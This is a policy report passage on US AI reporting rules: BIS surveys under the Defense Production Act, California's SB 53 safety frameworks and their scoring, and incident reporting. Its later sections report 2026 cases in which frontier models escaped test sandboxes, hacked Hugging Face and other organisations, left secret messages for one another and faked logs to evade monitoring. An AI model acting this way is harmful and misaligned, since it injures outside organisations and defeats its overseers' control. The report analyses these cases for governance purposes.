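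The critics had stronger arguments about duration and motive. Quarterly reports with no end date were unlike the single surveys BIS had conducted for decades. The White House also presented the reports to the public mainly as a safety measure, which would have helped a challenger argue that the industrial rationale was a pretext.

No court had settled the question when the order ended. Bullock thought only a company subject to the requirements could realistically sue, and none seemed inclined to. The broader complaint has continued since the order ended. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act a "general-purpose tool" for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy.

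### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent its mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a fact sheet released three days after the survey went out, said that the government had compelled developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results".

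Biden's adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, told an interviewer that officials wanted "to know AI systems are safe" before companies released them. The survey could not give them that assurance. According to Carrier Management, a trade publication for insurers, the companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, because NIST had not yet developed one. Officials therefore could not reliably compare one company's results with another's. Section 705 also gave BIS no power to stop a release, whatever a company reported.

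The survey also went out of date quickly. The fact sheet described a continuing duty to share information, but a questionnaire sent in January could not capture a test that a company ran in June, so BIS needed a rule that required ongoing reporting.

### The proposed quarterly reports

On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposal to make the reporting permanent. It would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organisations under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres counted as companies. All of them would have had to notify BIS if they were carrying out a training run above the general compute threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.

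BIS changed the order's definition of a cluster in two ways. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so a developer could not have avoided reporting simply by spreading a cluster over neighbouring buildings.

The notice itself was only an email. The substance would have come in the answers to the questions that followed.

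| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company notifies BIS of training runs and clusters planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| BIS sends its questions | None |
| Company answers | 30 days |
| Company completes an answer that BIS finds incomplete | 14 days |
| Company answers requests for clarification | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| Company with nothing further to report confirms this | Every quarter, for seven quarters |

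Looking six months ahead would have given BIS early warning of most large training runs, since they take a long time to prepare, but it would not have caught every change of plan. If a company had decided on 20 April to start a month-long run on 1 June, the run would have ended before the next notice was due on 15 July, and BIS might not have received detailed answers until mid-August.

The questions had to cover the items in the order but could go beyond them. Bullock saw this flexibility as one of the proposal's main strengths, because BIS could change its questions as models and testing methods changed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that BIS might also use the answers to decide whether to fund the development of particular kinds of model.

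Developers accepted the principle of mandatory reporting but argued about the details. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI went further, asking BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure and verify that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available.

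OpenAI's requests for standardised questions and a limit on how the reports could be used would have changed the nature of the scheme. Standardised questions are easier to answer and compare, but while testing methods are immature, officials also need to ask about any unusual test a company has just run. The limit on use might have kept BIS from using the reports to argue for stricter rules.

Chaudhry, by contrast, wanted BIS to ask for more. Companies tend to report average results, but the rare worst result matters most for a danger as severe as a biological attack. Chaudhry therefore wanted BIS to request raw data, including results that testers had discarded as anomalies. BIS would also request anonymous profiles of the testers, covering their expertise and financial ties to the developer, because a model can look safe if the people testing it for weapons knowledge know little about weapons.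 Developers would have to report unforeseen capabilities to BIS within a week of discovering them.

### What the government learned

Wilson Sonsini reported in September 2024 that Commerce had collected initial survey responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power.

BIS revealed almost nothing about the responses. Neither the proposed rule nor the accompanying press release includes any findings from the survey, such as the number of companies that replied, how well they protected their weights, or any test results. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the January exercise a "pilot survey", and the officials quoted in it describe what future reports would do. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that the reporting requirement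 "would help us understand" the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems.

The confidentiality rule partly explains this silence because BIS could not publish a company's answers. BIS might still have been able to release a general summary, since its ordinary surveys end in written assessments. But there were so few frontier companies that even a statement that two respondents had never tested for biological dangers could have identified them.

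The proposed rule gives some indirect evidence of what BIS knew. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a strikingly wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. BIS cited public research by Epoch AI, rather than its own survey, for the claim that all or virtually all models in use fell below the compute threshold. It may have been protecting the companies' answers, or the answers may have been inconclusive. BIS was also still asking the public how it should collect and store such sensitive data.

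The high threshold probably limited what BIS could learn from the survey about dangerous capabilities. If virtually no model had passed 10^26 operations, companies had few finished models whose red-team results they had to report. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above the threshold, came out a month after the order ended. BIS may also have asked about smaller models, and companies may have volunteered results for them. But the survey was better suited to collecting facts about training plans, clusters and security, which did not depend on a finished model or on the quality of a company's tests.

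### The revocation and the power that remains

Bullock had expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of removing barriers to American AI.

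The proposed rule had taken its list of topics and its main threshold from the revoked order, and the quarterly notices never began. Bullock had hoped BIS would build institutional experience, but that experience was limited to one survey and one draft rule.

It is unclear whether BIS kept using the survey responses, passed them to other agencies or filed them away. Revoking Biden's order did not make them public, because section 705, not the order, protects their confidentiality. They would have lost value quickly anyway, since they described training plans and security in early 2024.

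Section 705 survived the revocation, but it depends on Congress renewing the DPA. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections that do not expire, and section 705 is not among them. Most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026 and, in December 2025, extended it to 30 September 2026.

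The latest extension is shorter still. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft section of a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reports that Trump invoked the DPA in October, after the old expiry date. Section 705 is therefore in force in early December 2026, but will lapse within days unless Congress acts again.

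A longer renewal has support in the House. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. The bill would let the president put government orders first only in a declared emergency, disaster or public health crisis. It would also widen the definition of national defense, with more emphasis on public health.

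BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that BIS and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) would survey about 500 organisations on obstacles to using 3D printing in defense manufacturing. As long as section 705 remains in force, BIS could send AI developers another questionnaire under the 2012 delegation, without a new law from Congress.

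## Safety frameworks and transparency reports published under SB 53

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their risk assessments, so that anyone can compare them. BIS, by contrast, kept the answers to its 2024 survey secret. SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch".

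### Who has to publish

A few of SB 53's duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold. Most apply only to large frontier developers, which must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. This total includes the revenue of parent companies and subsidiaries, so a small laboratory owned by a technology giant counts as a large developer. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold little is not a large developer.

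Few companies had crossed the compute threshold when Newsom signed the law. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories would probably follow soon. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

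Under the text of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, a large developer can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a short report and avoid misleading statements, but SB 53 sets no penalty for violating these requirements.

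According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The total could be higher, since one careless release might involve several violations, but the statute has no rule for counting them.

### What the documents must contain

A large developer has to publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

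- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- reducing the risks that these assessments reveal
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
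- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risks from its own use of its models

The item on thresholds reflects an amendment by a California State Assembly committee, which drew on the California working group's report. The verb "approaches" gives companies a lot of discretion. A developer that never uses outside assessors could arguably satisfy the fifth item by saying so.

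The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. On a literal reading, a developer could loosen a rule on the day it releases a model and tell the public almost a month later.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on a model no later than the day it deploys that model. The report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and the developer's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework.

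A company can put the required information in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already issued with new models, so the extra work for them is modest. The duty to publish begins when the company gives others access to the model for ordinary use. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment, and neither does using it only inside the company. Separate confidential summaries to Cal OES cover internal use.

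### A standard that each developer writes for itself

SB 53 lets each large developer decide which capabilities are dangerous, how to look for them and what to do if it finds them, then requires the developer to follow the safety framework it wrote. The law does not prescribe tests or set an acceptable level of risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk specifies an amount of harm, but not how probable that harm must be before a developer has to stop.

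Because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, the state can enforce that duty without a technical standard. Suppose a company promises that an outside team will spend two weeks before every release testing whether the model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. If the company releases a model after three days of testing, the attorney general can prove a violation with the framework, the testers' contract and the dates of testing and release. The attorney general does not have to show that two weeks was the right length or that the model was dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission has used a similar method for decades against companies that break their own privacy policies, although the United States has no general federal privacy law that sets what those policies must promise.

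But the method also gives companies a reason to promise less. If the company had written that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate", its framework would have allowed three days of testing or none at all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Lawyers who want to keep a client out of court will usually prefer such wording.

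Several things discourage companies from writing vague or weak frameworks. The attorney general could argue that a framework too vague to describe any thresholds doesn't comply, though the statute doesn't specify how much detail is enough. Researchers and customers can see which companies promise less than their competitors. Companies also have to justify material changes. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argued that the law would keep developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew fiercer. That is right about quiet changes, but a company can still abandon a commitment openly, and SB 53 doesn't require its justification to be a good one.

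Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

### Two documents for each company

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It called the plan its Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI likewise published a separate document to cover its legal obligations, the Frontier Governance Framework. It described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages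 the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

The older policies focus on larger disasters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, while its legal framework uses the statute's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Anthropic's voluntary policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for extremes such as threats to human existence.

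A company that keeps a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework SB 53 requires can also choose which promises become legally binding. In February 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic explained the change, but SB 53 doesn't appear to have required an explanation, because the commitment was in the voluntary policy. Voluntary documents can still have legal consequences, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

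### One clause, five answers

The requirement to describe thresholds is the closest SB 53 comes to making developers report how dangerous a model is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) sets the relevant passages of several companies' policies side by side. The table shows how five developers deal with one danger, a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. The xAI text dates from before the law took effect.

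| Developer and document | Capability that raises concern | How the company decides whether a model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, March 2026 | Meaningful assistance with cyberattacks; at a higher tier, complete autonomous operations | Descriptions in words, each linked to a safety argument that the company has to make |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Removing the bottlenecks that stop small groups from scaling up attacks; at a higher tier, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Test scores chosen in advance as warning signs, then other evidence and "holistic judgment" |
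| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Enough help to attackers to create a risk of severe harm | Early-warning tests, with an alert set slightly below the critical level |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | A substantial contribution to any of three catastrophic outcomes | For two of the outcomes, scores on a simple set of challenges and then on a complex set |
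| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Offensive cyber capabilities | Benchmarks, but no threshold score for this danger |

Meta's approach to hacking would be the easiest to enforce, because it depends only on whether a model reaches a set score. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta discloses no threshold scores and commits only to a combination of automated tests, red-teaming and studies with human participants. xAI sets a numerical threshold for biology and chemistry, using an internal set of harmless and restricted questions, but none for hacking. Readers can't tell from these differences which company's models are safer.

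OpenAI is more open than most about the limits of its tests. Its framework treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous tier but can't establish that it has. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had. This is a sensible response to poor measurement, but the framework lets the company make the final decision by judging all the evidence itself.

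A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic then assess the risk that remains after safeguards, based on how large and how probable the harm would be. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if this remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but gives no figure for those levels. To prove that OpenAI had broken this promise, the attorney general would probably need evidence, such as internal messages, that the company itself had considered the risk too high.

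### How outsiders scored the frameworks

The most detailed assessment of these policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It scores the policies of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish them. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and are grouped into four areas of equal weight.

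Each company received one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0 percent if its policy didn't mention the subject to 100 percent if it met the highest standard. Firm wording such as "we will" earned a higher score than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by importance.

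Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent, the Emirati company G42 24 percent, Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18 percent, and xAI and NVIDIA each scored 16 percent. Magic scored 11 percent, Naver 10 percent and Cohere 8 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' answers on each criterion.

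| Area | Highest company score | Median | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column suggests which gaps are due to immature science. Companies can borrow governance practices such as board risk committees and internal audits from banks and airlines. Between them, the twelve companies had already written down most of the governance practices the researchers wanted, but the typical company hadn't adopted them. In risk analysis, the combined best answers reached only 39 percent, which Stelling and colleagues think may be because good methods don't yet exist. A state that wanted to demand more without waiting for evaluation science could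 start with governance.

The gaps in risk analysis are basic. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. None scored above 10 percent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as stopping 99 percent of attempts to bypass them. Most defined thresholds with phrases like "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help was meaningful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was a rare exception, as one of its thresholds for self-improving AI was progress equal to a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

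Precise thresholds can be inconvenient for the company that sets them. A draft of xAI's policy included specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded them on hacking tests. The final version, published in August 2025, omitted the thresholds. It also replaced a commitment to have outside teams test xAI's safeguards with a statement that the company "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Under SB 53, a large developer that made changes like these to its framework would have to publish a justification.

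The researchers scored what companies wrote, so a careful company with a thin document could score below a careless one with a detailed document. They checked whether a promise was present, not whether it was good, so a company could earn credit for thresholds that were far too high. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its policy, which came third. The leading score was for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, not the framework that Anthropic must legally follow in California.

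Another reason for the low scores is that the researchers chose a standard they didn't expect AI companies to meet yet. Nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their practices. SB 53 doesn't require most of the practices on the researchers' list, so the low scores don't show that any company has broken the law. They do support the researchers' conclusion that the policies work better for a company's internal planning than for holding it to account.

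The Future of Life Institute has since graded companies' safety frameworks twice, using panels of outside experts. Between its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and the July 2026 edition, Anthropic rose from C+ to B- and Meta from D+ to C-. OpenAI stayed at C+, while Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C and xAI from D+ to D.

These grades cover roughly the first half-year of SB 53 and show no general improvement. They can't isolate the law's effect, because the panel changed slightly and European rules were also pushing companies to update their documents. The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades. They found that OpenAI's leadership could override its own safety advisory group, that Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment decisions, and that xAI's framework named nobody with the authority to decide. They also criticised a clause, adopted by several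 companies, that lets a developer relax its safeguards if competitors don't apply similar ones. If every company relies on such a clause, one company's lapse can lower the standard for all of them while each still follows its framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework called for special safeguards in such cases to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. A watchdog group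 called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

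A court could settle that part of the dispute, since judges routinely interpret unclear documents. Whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy is harder to settle. OpenAI said it did not, citing substitute tests and the opinion of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

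The attorney general can therefore enforce a company's own promises without a technical standard only when they describe something outsiders can observe, such as a date, a signature or a test that took place. If a promise depends on what a model can do, the attorney general would have to prove in court that the model had an ability nobody can measure well, and OpenAI could point to its tests.

The law's good-faith exception would only partly help OpenAI. It protects reasonable but mistaken statements about compliance, but it doesn't apply to the penalty for failing to follow a framework. In practice, ambiguous wording in a framework may offer similar protection, because a company can argue that it complied with a plausible reading of its own rule.

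Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked for a stricter law in 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering its competitors. OpenAI may have been responding to the break-in, seeking an advantage, or both, but its motives don't determine whether the stricter rules would be worth having.

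### Free speech and trade secrets

A law that makes companies publish something must comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. American courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell, but are more suspicious of laws that make a company express opinions on a contested subject.

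California has lost cases of this kind. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, the same court objected to requiring online businesses to assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material.

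A developer could use both rulings to attack the part of SB 53 that calls for a summary of a company's views on catastrophic risk, since such a summary is closer to an opinion than to a plain fact like a model's release date. California could answer that the law concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not which lawful speech a website should carry, and that companies choose their own thresholds and wording. California's argument seems stronger, though the two rulings leave real doubt. The freedom that lets companies make vague promises may also help the law survive a challenge, because a statute that dictated how they must describe risk would compel more of their speech.

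Forcing companies to publish trade secrets raises a separate constitutional problem, because the government may not take private property without compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' secret ingredient lists public. A requirement to publish a model's training methods in full might face the same objection.

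SB 53 avoids most of this conflict by letting developers redact their documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as those concerns allow, and developers must keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute gives readers no procedure for challenging a redaction, but the attorney general could seek the original in a lawsuit.

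## Reporting dangerous incidents to the state

Frameworks and transparency reports describe a developer's plans and tests. SB 53 also requires developers to report dangerous incidents confidentially to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In the law's findings, legislators wrote that timely reports would alert officials to emerging risks and help them respond if dangerous capabilities appeared in frontier models. Such capabilities appeared in the summer of 2026, when models from several companies broke into outside organisations' computer systems. According to Cal OES, however, the law did not require OpenAI to report the best-known case. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it.

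### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. The text that AGORA reproduces defines these as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
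- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased

The clause on catastrophic risk applies only if the harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the model did one of three things. It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaped the control of its developer or user; or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Harm doesn't count if it comes from information already publicly available in much the same form, or from lawful federal government activity.

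A catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable", so a developer could argue that a disaster nobody had anticipated did not result from one. If the disaster caused 50 deaths, the clause on loss of control might still apply.

The last amendments to SB 53 added the condition of death or bodily injury to the clauses on weights and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. An earlier press release from the California State Senate described the bill as covering "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", with no mention of injuries. Over the same period, legislators lowered the number of deaths in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100, the figure in a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, to 50. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology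 industry.

The injury condition matters most when someone steals a model. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights in March and uses them in December to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer has no duty to report the theft in March, when officials could still warn likely targets. The duty begins only once the patient has died, and the developer may never find out that the attackers used its model.

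### Deadlines and summaries

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES gives the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more later.

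Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review the reports developers submit, but can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold.

Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company with poor monitoring gets more time. The statute also doesn't specify whether a developer discovers an incident when it notices the event or when it realises that it meets the definition. In the stolen-weights example, those two moments are at least nine months apart.

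Cal OES keeps the reports confidential, and they are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also give the Legislature and the governor an aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without the companies' names. Cal OES will have the same difficulty BIS had with its survey, because there are so few companies that readers can easily guess which one a summary describes. The summary covers only critical safety incidents, so the first one may leave out the most serious AI security failures of 2026.

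### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used weaker safeguards than in its released products so that it could measure the models' full ability, and it ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test, although nobody had told them to attack another company. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 AI agents (copies of the models working on their own towards a goal) joined the attack. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

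OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage, but the leaders handling it do not understand the significance of the earlier signs |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
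| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring flags suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI went public one day after making the connection, so a 15-day deadline running from 20 July to 4 August would not have sped up the disclosure. The longer delay came before OpenAI understood what its models were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access within 15 days of the first sightings in late May, Cal OES would have known about the problem in the first half of June, about a month before the break-in.

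Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI decide what outsiders could investigate. The company invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised their work but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when. Officials with a right to a full report could have asked OpenAI about this.

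### Why no report was due

Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director responsible for homeland security, told state legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. He does not explain this clause by clause in the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), but most of the reasons are clear from the statute.

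The clauses on weights and loss of control both require a death or bodily injury, and nobody was killed or injured. Without that requirement, the loss-of-control clause would have applied, because models that leave a closed test and attack another company are out of control in the ordinary sense.

The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the statute's catastrophic-risk clause lists both kinds of conduct. But the clause would apply only if the damage exceeded $1 billion, and nothing suggests that it came close.

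The deception clause is harder to dismiss because it does not require harm. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at getting around OpenAI's monitoring. The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in this clause and covers only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it explains the lack of a report partly by saying that the law excludes evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

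Whether the deception clause applied therefore depends mainly on whether the agents' behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that it did, since OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. The argument against is that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, running with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. John Lindsay, who represented OpenAI at the hearing, stressed that these conditions were not typical of normal use. SB 53 provides no method for choosing between these arguments. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

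Even the people responsible for the law described its thresholds loosely. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that a loss of control had to be foreseeably capable of killing or seriously injuring 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, but a single injury would be enough under the clause on loss of control. She also complained, fairly, that the law had "gaping holes", because a very significant cyberattack could cause well under $1 billion in damage. She thought the state would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary accounts than from SB 53's reports.

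Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a reasonable justification for excluding ordinary email scams, which can affect any business, but a weaker one for a definition that excludes an autonomous attack by the company's own models. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach.

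More than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Bauer-Kahan asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its new online portal. Snow replied that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but gave no number. He said that Cal OES had briefed developers on their reporting duties after the incidents and was still writing its procedures for responding to reports.

### Other break-ins in 2026

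OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to look for similar cases. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that her company had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs because of the Hugging Face incident and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access. The organisations' names closely resembled those of the fictional targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, brought the total to four.

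If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to Cal OES, Anthropic might never have searched its logs. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to other public bodies, but it doesn't provide for prompt warnings to other developers. An anonymized annual summary would have arrived months later with few details.

In July, KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not mean their models had never escaped. Meta disclosed a case within weeks, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google had confirmed its own cases.

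The company responsible for an incident was not always the first to disclose it. Mission Local describes a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Reuters later tied the incident to OpenAI.

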